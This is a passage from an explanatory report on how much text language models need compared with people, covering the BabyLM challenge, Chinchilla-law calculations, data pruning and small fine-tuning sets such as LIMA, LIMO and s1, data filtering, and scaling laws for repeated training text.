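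The ratio of a model's input to a person's measures data efficiency only if both end up equally able, and they don't. A model trained on tens of trillions of tokens can write code in dozens of programming languages and answer questions about tax law, Norse poetry and organic chemistry, which no 18-year-old can do. Many of its tokens went toward that breadth. One of Patel's readers pointed out that people would also do much worse than models at predicting the next token, the task models are trained on. A fairer comparison would give a model about as much text as a child gets and test what it learned.

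### BabyLM: training on a child's ration of text

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual research competition that began in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, a generous estimate of what a child hears by about age 12. A harder version limits them to 10 million. In the organisers' first collection, 56% of the text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% of the text was meant for children or suitable for them.

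The main test, BLiMP, measures grammar with pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. A supplement to BLiMP covers questions and dialogue. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

MSGS tests whether a model tends to learn grammatical rules or surface ones. In one task, the model learns to label sentences that contain an adjective, but every such sentence in training also contains the word "the". The model is then tested on sentences with only one of the two features, which shows whether it learned to look for adjectives or for "the". Scores run from −1, if it always follows the surface feature, to 1, if it always follows the grammatical one.

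Warstadt and colleagues received 162 models in the first year and ran the same tests on Llama 2, a large model from Meta. ELC-BERT won, and the baseline is a standard small model that the organisers trained.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
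| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

ELC-BERT beat Llama 2, which had trained on about 16,000 times as much text. But its overall lead comes from MSGS, a test that makes up a fifth of the total score. Without MSGS, Llama 2 would be slightly ahead. The organisers had also removed every test item containing a word that appeared fewer than two times in the 10-million-word collection. This kept the tests within a child's vocabulary, so Llama 2 couldn't score higher by knowing more words. On GLUE, Llama 2 worked from examples in its prompt, while the entrants gave their models extra training on each task.

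The grammar results are more convincing. The best small model came within about 3% of human performance on BLiMP, and Llama 2 did no better despite training on much more text. So a model can learn most of what BLiMP tests from as much language as a child gets. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) concludes that BabyLM and similar models still fall short of human accuracy on tests of syntax.

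Some models learned from less text by using more compute. The first competition let entrants train on the text as many times as they liked. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) found that models which used more compute scored reliably higher, even with so little data. Since 2025 the organisers have limited competition entries to about ten passes through the text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that they did so because no child hears every sentence hundreds of times, and because well-funded teams could buy an advantage.

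Imitating how children learn has helped surprisingly little. Many teams in the first year ordered the text from easy to hard, as a school curriculum does, and most gained nothing from it. In the second year, no model that trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. Choshen and colleagues report that no model that learned by interacting with a teacher model beat the best text-only entries. The retrospective analysis also found no consistent benefit from speech addressed to children. Changes to the architecture, the training objective and the choice of text worked better. The most successful design of the second year combined next-token prediction with filling in blanked-out words.

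Small models also lack large models' useful ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. When the organisers first tested BabyLM models this way on GLUE tasks, the models often did no better than guessing. Choshen and colleagues still describe learning from a prompt as hard to instil at this scale. BabyLM shows that grammar doesn't require trillions of tokens, but it leaves open whether broad knowledge or the ability to learn new tasks does.

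### Is the comparison with people fair?

Critics of the human comparison say that billions of years of evolution were the brain's pretraining, so a newborn doesn't start from nothing as a model does. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, which allows one byte for each of its 3 billion letters. It would fit in 0.75 gigabytes, because there are only four possible letters and each needs just two bits. Kimi K3's parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, about 3,700 times as much as the genome would at that smaller size. Patel thinks evolution found good settings and training objectives for the brain, but that people acquire their knowledge during their lives.

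The genome is too small to hold inherited knowledge on that scale, but it can still carry strong tendencies, such as attending to faces and voices or expecting objects to persist. These may save a great deal of data. If so, the objection partly supports the case for less data, since whatever evolution found must be compact enough for engineers to write down. It may still be very hard to find, because natural selection searched over an enormous number of lifetimes.

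Children also see, hear and touch the world around them, which a word count leaves out. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood when the senses are included. If the total is 100 billion, Qwen3's training set is only 360 times as large. But there is no standard rate for converting sights into tokens, and by other methods a person receives at least as much data as the model. The eyes send the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 470 terabytes over 18 years of waking life, while Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens take up about 144 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Most of this visual data is highly repetitive, however, so its raw size greatly overstates how much there is to learn from it.

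Patel's better reply is that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else. Hu and colleagues note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although studies have linked sight to faster learning. This is strong evidence that no single sense supplies most of what makes people intelligent. But blind and deaf children still learn through their other senses, so it doesn't show that a person could learn from words alone. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. That is doubtful for children who grow up among signers, since a signed conversation conveys about as much as a spoken one.

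Another objection is that models can already learn quickly after training. A current model can often use an unfamiliar programming library correctly after reading its manual once. One reader of Patel's essay argued that by this measure models learn languages from far less material than people do. The reader may well be right about speed, but what a model learns from a prompt doesn't change its parameters, so without a separate memory it is lost when the conversation ends. The ability also seems to depend on large-scale pretraining, as the BabyLM results suggest. And if prompts were enough to teach a model professional work, companies would have little reason to hire hundreds of experts for each skill.

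This leads to the view that an adult should be compared with a trained model rather than a blank one. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Patel counts those years as training data and still finds that Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Part of that difference comes from hardware, because the network that steers a car has to fit on the car's computer, and small models need more data to reach the same performance.

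The published figures for Olmo 3 allow a similar comparison for language. Pretraining the smaller model took about 30,000 times as many tokens as Patel's 18-year-old takes in. If pretraining corresponds to growing up, only post-training should count, and that took 45 billion tokens, or about 225 times a person's total. On that assumption, the gap shrinks by more than 99%. The remaining gap is still substantial, because it compares post-training alone with everything a person hears and reads in 18 years. But post-training also covers many more subjects than anyone studies.

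This comparison is the strongest support for the less-data position, because even a model with all the background knowledge that pretraining can supply needs much more practice than an educated adult to learn a trade. As Patel puts it, someone with an education doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language.

### Could bigger models close the gap?

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain is very large. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel puts the biggest current models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, people may learn from less data simply because their brains are bigger than the models.

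The Chinchilla law allows a calculation of how much size could save. Its formula includes a size term, A/N^α, which depends on the number of parameters, and a text term, B/D^β, which depends on the number of tokens. Start with a compute-optimal model. If its developer makes it 1% larger and cuts the text by 1%, the compute stays the same. The size term falls by about α% of its value and the text term rises by about β% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel out, since otherwise the developer could lower the loss by shifting the balance. Therefore

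α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is thus β/α times the text term, and together they add up to

(1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Now let the model become infinitely large, so that the size term vanishes. The developer can cut the text from D to a smaller amount, D₀, until the text term alone has grown to the old total:

B/D₀^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

D/D₀ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the result is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Other fits give similar results. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents give about 7, and Qin and colleagues' give about 8.6. The constants A and B drop out, so the limit is the same for small and large training budgets.

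Even that saving would need an infinitely large model. Going from 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion would, by the original constants, reduce the text needed by a factor of about 4.5. Training would take about 4.4 times the compute, because the model grows twentyfold, which is more than the dataset shrinks. If people were 50,000 times as data-efficient as current models, an infinitely large model would narrow the gap to about 6,000 times. Patel concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

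The limit holds only for models that start at the compute-optimal ratio, and many current ones don't. Most of the avoidable loss of the heavily overtrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 comes from its small size. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply that an infinitely large model could match it with about 90 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, a reduction of more than 150-fold. Ninety billion tokens is still about 450 times what Patel's 18-year-old takes in, but the reduction means that some of the data in today's training sets only makes up for the models' small size.

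The formula is also a doubtful guide to very large models trained on very little text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, far fewer than 100 trillion, let alone infinity. It treats limited size and limited text as separate sources of error, while other laws couple the two, which can change the limit. Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. One of Patel's readers suggested that below some level of loss a model might become much better at learning from a prompt or from RL, so a modest reduction in loss could greatly reduce the data needed later.

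The law's most important limitation is that it describes training in which a model sees each piece of text only once. A developer short of text would reuse it, and people probably learn from the same experience more than once too. Warstadt and colleagues cite evidence that the brain replays some of its experiences, which gives it further chances to learn from them. The calculation therefore gives good reason to think that enlarging models won't bring them to human data efficiency if everything else about training stays the same. It sets no limit on what a very large model could learn by going over the same text many times, or on what a different training method could achieve.

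## Can a small, well-chosen dataset replace a large one?

Under the Chinchilla formula, making a model bigger only modestly reduces the text it needs. Developers can also cut the text directly, by keeping only the part a model learns most from. In post-training, a thousand good examples sometimes work as well as tens of thousands of ordinary ones. In pretraining, strict selection helps when compute is scarce but may do harm when compute is plentiful, because it discards text that a large model could still have learned from.

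### How developers select text

Most pretraining text goes through several kinds of selection. Deduplication removes pages that repeat all or most of another page's wording. Simple rules discard pages that look like menus, spam or lists of keywords. A classifier, a small model trained to tell good text from ordinary web text, scores the remaining pages, and developers keep those above a cut-off.

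*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied five common filters to a random sample of Common Crawl and measured how much text was left.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a language classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
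| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these rules and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

How well a filter works depends on how well its makers define quality, as the Beam team found with technical web text. Mohri and colleagues also cite Saada and colleagues' finding that a quality classifier can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

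To prune a dataset by difficulty, a developer trains a model briefly, measures its error on each training example, and drops the examples the model already gets right. This assumes that the model has little left to learn from easy examples.

### Why pruning could beat the power law

Error usually falls as a power of the amount of data, so each improvement takes more data than the one before. Cutting an error rate from 3% to 2% can take ten times the data. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that this slow pace comes from picking examples at random, and that choosing them well could make error fall exponentially instead.

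A toy case shows why. Suppose a program has to find a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example is a number labelled "above" or "below". After 1,000 random numbers, only the nearest one on each side of the cut-off matters, and those two are about 0.002 apart. Halving that gap takes roughly another 1,000 random numbers. But if someone always picks the middle of the remaining gap, each number halves it, so nine numbers are enough to narrow it to about 0.002.

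Sorscher and colleagues mathematically analyzed a simple classifier with many inputs. With random examples, its error follows a power law, halving each time the dataset doubles. With the hardest examples, those closest to the boundary between the two classes, the error can fall exponentially, so that each halving takes about the same number of extra examples. This holds only if the developer keeps a smaller share of the pool as the pool grows. Keeping a fixed share, such as the hardest tenth, eventually brings back the power law. Pruning a dataset this way therefore mainly saves training compute. The model trains on fewer examples, but someone still has to collect a larger pool to choose them from, so pruning helps little if text runs short.

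The method also needs plenty of data to begin with. When the pool is small, the model hasn't yet learned the basics, so keeping the hardest examples does worse than choosing at random, and keeping the easy ones is better. The ranking also has to be accurate. Sorscher and colleagues measured accuracy as the angle between the boundary used for ranking and the true one. At 10 degrees, there is nothing to gain from keeping less than 24% of the pool, however large it is. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

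Sorscher and colleagues compared ten practical ranking methods on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and most did poorly. The best let them discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. ImageNet's makers had already removed many uninformative pictures, so a rawer collection might allow more. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, a 2023 reply, argued that methods which score each example separately can't beat the power law when they keep 30% or less of the data, the range where the theory had predicted the largest gains.

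Pruning the data worked much better when the model was already pretrained. Sorscher and colleagues took a model pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned it on a smaller one. Training on a tenth of the smaller collection worked as well as training on all of it.

### Small sets in post-training

Language models show the same pattern. *LIMA* (2023) describes how researchers turned a 65-billion-parameter Meta model into an assistant with only 1,000 example prompts and answers. Judges tended to prefer its answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which had trained on 52 times as many examples. They rated its answers at least as good as Google's Bard's 58% of the time, although Claude and GPT-4 generally did better. But an assistant's tone and format are fairly easy to learn, so the result doesn't show whether a small set could also teach difficult reasoning.

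Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this with competition mathematics in *LIMO*. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, solved too often. They balanced the rest across topics and ended with 817 problems, each with a detailed solution. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on these scored 57.1% on AIME, an American high-school competition, and 94.8% on the easier MATH test. An earlier model trained on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5% and 59.2%.

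That comparison overstates the small set's benefit. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) lists an AIME score of 16.5% for Qwen2.5-32B before any such training. The larger set had apparently made the model worse at these problems, so the result reflects that set's faults as much as the strength of the 817 examples.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative experiment, because they compared their selection with the pool it came from. They gathered 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They then removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496. From these they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring questions that had needed long reasoning. Training on these 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

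They also used a technique called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software replaces the marker that would end its reasoning with the word "Wait", so the model continues and often catches a mistake. The table compares its AIME 2024 results with those of other models of about the same size.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model | None | 26.7% |
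| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave a score of 53.3%, which is one problem more than training on the chosen thousand without budget forcing and one fewer than with it, so the small set roughly matched the pool. Careful selection mattered, because a thousand examples picked at random, or only for length or variety, scored around 30% lower on average. But the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's model still produced a large further gain, and Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 could ever match them.

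Larger datasets also give better results on the hardest problems. Dohmatob and colleagues cite tests by Sun and colleagues on the most difficult AIME questions, where the starting model scored 1%. Training on a thousand examples raised the score to 28.4%, 10,000 to 52.1% and a million to 64.9%. Quality still mattered, since a different set of 114,000 examples gave only 47.9%, less than the set of 10,000. But about a thousand examples were not enough to match any of the larger sets.

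Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast with a theory similar to that of Sorscher and colleagues. They simulated a linear classifier with little or much data and with accurate or inaccurate labels. Aggressive pruning worked best only when data were abundant and labels accurate. In the other three cases, it was best to keep all the data. They liken most AIME problems to the case with accurate labels, because Qwen is already good at them, and the hardest problems to the case with inaccurate labels. The explanation fits the results, but they devised it afterwards, and a linear classifier is very different from a language model writing proofs.

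### Do the examples teach, or draw out what the model knows?

All three small datasets were used to train models that had already been pretrained on enormous ones. Meta had pretrained LIMA's starting model on about 1.4 trillion tokens, and Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. Even if each of the thousand s1 examples ran to 10,000 tokens, they would total 10 million, less than a millionth of Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Ye and colleagues hypothesize that the model learned the mathematics in pretraining and that the examples merely show it how to use that knowledge. They note that Llama 3 trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone, about twice the entire training set they give for Llama 2. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also interprets the thousand-example result as a sign that the ability was latent in the pretrained model.

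The errors in s1's training data support this reading. Muennighoff and colleagues graded the thousand chosen solutions and found only 53.6% correct. Examples that are wrong almost half the time are a poor way to teach mathematics, but they can still show a model how to work slowly and check itself. Another result is harder to reconcile with this reading. When the researchers let the starting model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, it still scored below s1. But this method discards correct answers that come up rarely, so the starting model may have had the ability and seldom used it.

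To separate the two readings, researchers could pretrain several copies of one model on the same total number of tokens, varying the amount of mathematics from almost none to a trillion tokens, and then train every copy on the same thousand examples. If the examples supply the ability, the copy pretrained on little mathematics should gain about as much as the others. If they only draw out an ability the model already has, the gain should grow with the amount of mathematics in pretraining, and the copies trained on little of it should need far more examples to catch up. Researchers could also have each copy attempt every test problem several hundred times before the extra training. Problems that a copy never solves beforehand but solves reliably afterwards would be evidence that the examples supplied the ability.

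The results so far probably reflect some of both, since a thousand examples help a lot with ordinary competition problems but not with the hardest ones. Either way, small datasets can cut the cost of hiring experts to write examples, but the results don't yet show that a developer could skip pretraining on trillions of tokens. Other large models also produced the reasoning in these datasets, so even the thousand examples depended on a great deal of pretraining.

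### A dataset that was mostly redundant

Researchers in materials science have removed most of a training set before training began, without relying on a large pretrained model. They use quantum-mechanical simulations to calculate how electrons are distributed around the atoms of a material. These simulations are slow, so the researchers train neural networks to imitate them. Each training example represents one point in space, with a description of the nearby atoms as the input and the electron density at that point as the output.

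In November 2026 the press reported that such networks could lose 99% of their training data and still work. The research behind these reports, *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials* (Hossain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2025), covers aluminium, water, an alloy of silicon, germanium and tin, and an alloy of chromium, iron, cobalt and nickel. Each training set held between 39 and 51 million points, according to a Polish news report on the study, *Zabrali modelom AI aż 99% danych. Nie uwierzysz, co stało się później* (Łysoń, 2026).

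Hossain and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which data points to keep. Keeping only the hardest points failed badly once more than 40% to 60% of the data was removed, because the networks were no longer trained on ordinary cases. Random selection preserved the original accuracy with up to 40% to 80% removed, depending on the material. The best method, sampling points from every level of difficulty, could remove 80% to 90% with almost no loss of accuracy. When it removed 99%, errors rose, but the energies calculated from the networks' predictions stayed within one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of chemical accuracy, for every material except the four-metal alloy. Networks trained on a tenth of the data also performed as well as the originals on defects, higher temperatures and mixtures absent from their training data. With only 1% of the data, performance again fell short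 for the four-metal alloy.

So much of the data was redundant because electrons respond mainly to nearby atoms. Millions of points have nearly the same surroundings, and the network learns nearly the same thing from each of them. Each point was described by 236 to 295 numbers, but by most estimates the points varied in only about 65 to 90 independent ways.

Moerman, Poltavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Atoms that Matter*, found similar redundancy in a far larger collection of more than 110 million structures. They used less than 1% of the data to train networks to predict the forces between atoms. The average error in the energy released or absorbed when a material forms rose from 56 to between 63 and 74 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Random samples did almost as well as carefully designed ones, so most of the reduction in data was possible because the collection was redundant,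 not because the samples were well chosen. Errors grew more on kinds of structures that the collection lacked, such as separate layers and fragments.

Text is probably much less redundant than these materials datasets, which contain many slight variations on the same starting structures. A random 1% of the materials data still contains nearly every common arrangement of atoms. A random 1% of the web would likewise contain all the grammar a model needs, but it would lose most rare facts. A fact that appears on ten pages has only about a one-in-ten chance of being included. Choosing data well could also save materials researchers most of their simulation work. Hossain and colleagues had to run all the simulations before they could discard most of the results, but Moerman and colleagues' method can pick structures before anyone simulates them. For language models, the scarce resource is the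 text itself, and leaving some out doesn't give a developer any more of it.

### When the unfiltered web wins

Strict filtering makes a shortage of text worse. The full DCLM-Baseline dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens, filtered from a pool of 240 trillion. Training a trillion-parameter model on the 21 trillion tokens projected by Hoffmann and colleagues would take between five and six passes through the dataset. Repeated text loses value, noticeably after about four passes. At some point, worse text that the model hasn't seen must be more useful than another pass through the filtered text.

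Mohri and colleagues looked for that point. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the pool, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for whatever number of passes gave the best result. They measured the loss on cleaned web pages, educational text and synthetic textbooks, where filtering should be most likely to help.

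Models trained with little compute did worst on the unfiltered pool, and the smallest model showed no sign that it would ever do better on the pool than on the more loosely filtered versions. But models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions once they had trained long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which may have been too few for a fair test, so the team repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of the same quality. The unfiltered pool still gave better results.

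In one test, they also shuffled the words of extra web pages and mixed this junk into the pool. Small models got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model did better than it had without the shuffled pages, even when these outnumbered the real text two to one. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" and "capital", so a model can learn something from it. Size probably matters because a large model has room to handle junk separately, while in a small one the junk competes with good text for the same parameters.

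False statements are different because a model repeatedly trained on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and used a model to judge whether the pages supported or contradicted the right answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one. That is reassuring, but results from four exam subjects aren't a good guide to medical rumours or conspiracy theories.

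The larger the pool of text, the more training a model needs before unfiltered text beats filtered text. For the billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool of 670 million tokens overtook its RefinedWeb version after about one pass, but a pool of 10 billion tokens took about ten passes. A pool 15 times as large thus needed roughly 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model never did better on the unfiltered version of the larger pool. Extending these trends to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and ten times that of the largest run expected by 2030 in a forecast they cite.

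One version of the estimate assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumes four passes over the pool. If compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the first implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters that goes through the pool some 42 times, and the second implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters. Both are far larger than any model in use. The projection also extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large, which would contain many more duplicates than a small sample does. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than it supports the date.

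Strict filtering still helps developers with ordinary budgets. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compares German-language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 to 200 billion tokens. After the same kind of instruction training, a 350-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of a small, information-rich selection, repeated many times, gave better answers than a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of random text. The smaller model also used about 30% less compute by the 6ND estimate. Repetition helped only when the selected text was good enough, and one of the filtered sets did poorly.

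These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues. The German team compared models at fixed token budgets, where every poor page takes the place of a better one. Mohri and colleagues kept training until the models had little left to learn from the good text and anything new had to come from the poor pages. Developers can also combine the two approaches by training repeatedly on their best text and once on the rest, much as Reflection AI repeated code more often than web pages when it trained Beam. Mohri and colleagues didn't test such mixtures, which might provide most of the benefit of training on the whole web with far less than 10³⁰ FLOP.

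## How much more can be learned from a fixed amount of text?

Developers who run short of new text can train on the old text again. Repeating text a few times works nearly as well as adding new text, but each repetition helps less than the one before. Eventually the model memorises its training data and gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to delay this. In small experiments, these methods match ordinary training on five to ten times as much text, though they use far more compute.

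### The value of a repeated token

Two years before the s1 experiment, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, many of them on the same text several times over. They then adjusted the Chinchilla law, replacing the number of training tokens with a smaller "effective" number, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

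U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. The fitted value of R* was about 15.4.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens and goes over them four times. Then R is 3, and

D′ = 100 + 100 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 373 billion

The model processes 400 billion tokens and learns about as much as it would from 373 billion new ones. With 40 passes, R is 39 and the model processes 4,000 billion tokens, but D′ is only about 1,520 billion. The fourth pass adds as much to D′ as 85 billion new tokens would, and the fortieth only as much as 8 billion. D′ never exceeds 1,640 billion, however often the developer repeats the text.

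The result for four passes is well supported. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times over on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. The forecast that text will run short around 2028 multiplies the usable stock by about four to allow for repetition. By this formula, a fourfold increase takes just over four passes.

The formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition. It assumes that the benefit can level off but never reverse, while in practice the loss can start rising again. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models trained for 44 passes, and they removed such outliers before fitting the formula.

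### When repetition does harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm to the Chinchilla law as a separate term. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

Here D counts every training token, repeated or not, so repetition still helps through the third term. The last term is the penalty for repetition, and P is a fitted constant. The penalty doubles if the developer doubles the number of extra passes, doubles the size of the model or halves the unique text. In a fuller version, which adds exponents, each extra pass increases the penalty more than the last.

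The penalty changes the advice to developers. The 2023 formula favoured spending extra compute on more passes rather than on larger models, whereas Lovelace and colleagues' law favours larger models and fewer passes once there is enough compute. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model recommended by each law, using 500 million unique tokens and a fixed budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The model based on the 2023 formula had 950 million parameters and reached a loss of 2.96 after seven passes. The model based on their own law had 2.2 billion parameters and reached a lower loss of 2.88 after three passes.

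Qin and colleagues kept the idea of an effective number of tokens but let R* vary with the size of the model and the amount of text. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their fitted constants give an R* of about 28 for a collection of 100 million tokens, 4.3 for 10 billion and 0.65 for a trillion. However many times a trillion tokens were repeated, the repeats would be worth at most 650 billion new tokens. That would limit large developers, but it is a long extrapolation from experiments whose biggest model had 600 million parameters.

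Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly and found that it lasted longer when the model had more text for its size, the reverse of what Qin and colleagues had found. For each model size, they trained models for a single pass over various amounts of fresh text, then worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each repeated run. A second pass over a token was worth 87% to 102% as much as a new token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, but only after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

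Chai and Xiong's measurements are probably the better guide, because calculating a token's value from a fitted law magnifies small errors in the loss. Batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates of its parameters, may also explain part of the difference. Qin and colleagues used batches of about 2 million tokens, so one pass over their smallest collection, 30 million tokens, would have given the model only about 14 updates. Repetition may have looked so valuable with that collection simply because the model needed more updates.

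Larger models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed amount of text. Chai and Xiong found that, with a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew along with the model, the best number hardly changed, but a developer facing a shortage has a fixed amount of text. Too much repetition can also be worse than none. In about a quarter of the comparisons, the repeated run ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

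The order of the repetitions also matters. Runs that repeated one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next had a much higher loss than runs that spread the same repetitions across the whole of training.

### Scarcity in one subject only

A developer who has little text in one language or subject can repeat it while adding new text of other kinds. For *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models this way. In the main experiment, they limited the German text to between 50 million and a billion tokens and mixed it with English web text that never repeated.

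Models trained on scarce German text mixed with plentiful English could use the German 15 to 20 times before more repetition stopped helping, compared with the usual limit of about four. For a model of 539 million parameters with 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training mix was 1.9%. Over a training run of about 54 billion tokens, that is about a billion German tokens, so the model sees each one about 20 times. The constant supply of new English text seems to keep the model from fitting the German too closely. Larger models began to overfit sooner, but they still reached a lower loss on German before that happened.

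Commercial developers seem to repeat data much less than these limits allow. Reflection AI and DeepMind repeated some favoured sources only two to four times when training Beam and Chinchilla, and both could probably have repeated their best sources more.

Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating a small set of the best text with accepting more text of slightly lower quality. After 30 billion training tokens, mixtures built on the top 1% of web pages had reached a loss of 2.80 at best, and those built on roughly the top 10% had reached 2.33. This fits with Mohri and colleagues' finding that strict filters hurt performance in long training runs. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text could help as much as doubling the English text, even on tests of English alone.

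### 200 million tokens and no limit on compute

The laws for repeated text mostly describe models trained with ordinary settings. Kim and colleagues asked how much improving the settings could help if compute were unlimited. They took 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as Patel's 18-year-old has taken in, and looked for the lowest possible loss on unseen text.

With ordinary settings, the models soon overfit. Suppose one blog in the collection contains the sentence "My sister Anna lives in Leeds". After 30 passes, a large model may predict "Leeds" with near certainty. This lowers its loss on the training text but teaches it nothing about English, and it may wrongly predict "Leeds" when another page says where an Anna lives. Adding parameters made the overfitting worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with this standard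 recipe was 3.75.

The most effective single remedy was an old technique called weight decay. At every update, the training program shrinks each parameter by a small fraction, so a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up. Correct grammar survives this shrinking better than Anna's address because thousands of sentences reinforce the grammar and only one contains the address. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. With a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) of 0.001, this shrinks each parameter by 0.01% per update. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value.

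With the right weight decay for each size, larger models did better again. The loss followed the formula

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43. The formula gives about 3.47 for 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, so this limit doesn't require much extrapolation.

### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble is a group of models that make each prediction together. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with different random starting parameters and the text in a different order, and averaged their outputs. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their penalties are 0.1 and 2.3, an average of 1.2. Averaging their outputs gives the token a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.7. Averaging therefore helps when the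 models make different mistakes, and each model memorises somewhat different things.

| Method | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best model | 3.75 | Measured |
| One regularised model, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | Measured |
| Eight models of 300 million parameters | 3.32 | Measured |
| One 300-million-parameter model distilled from the eight | 3.36 | Measured |
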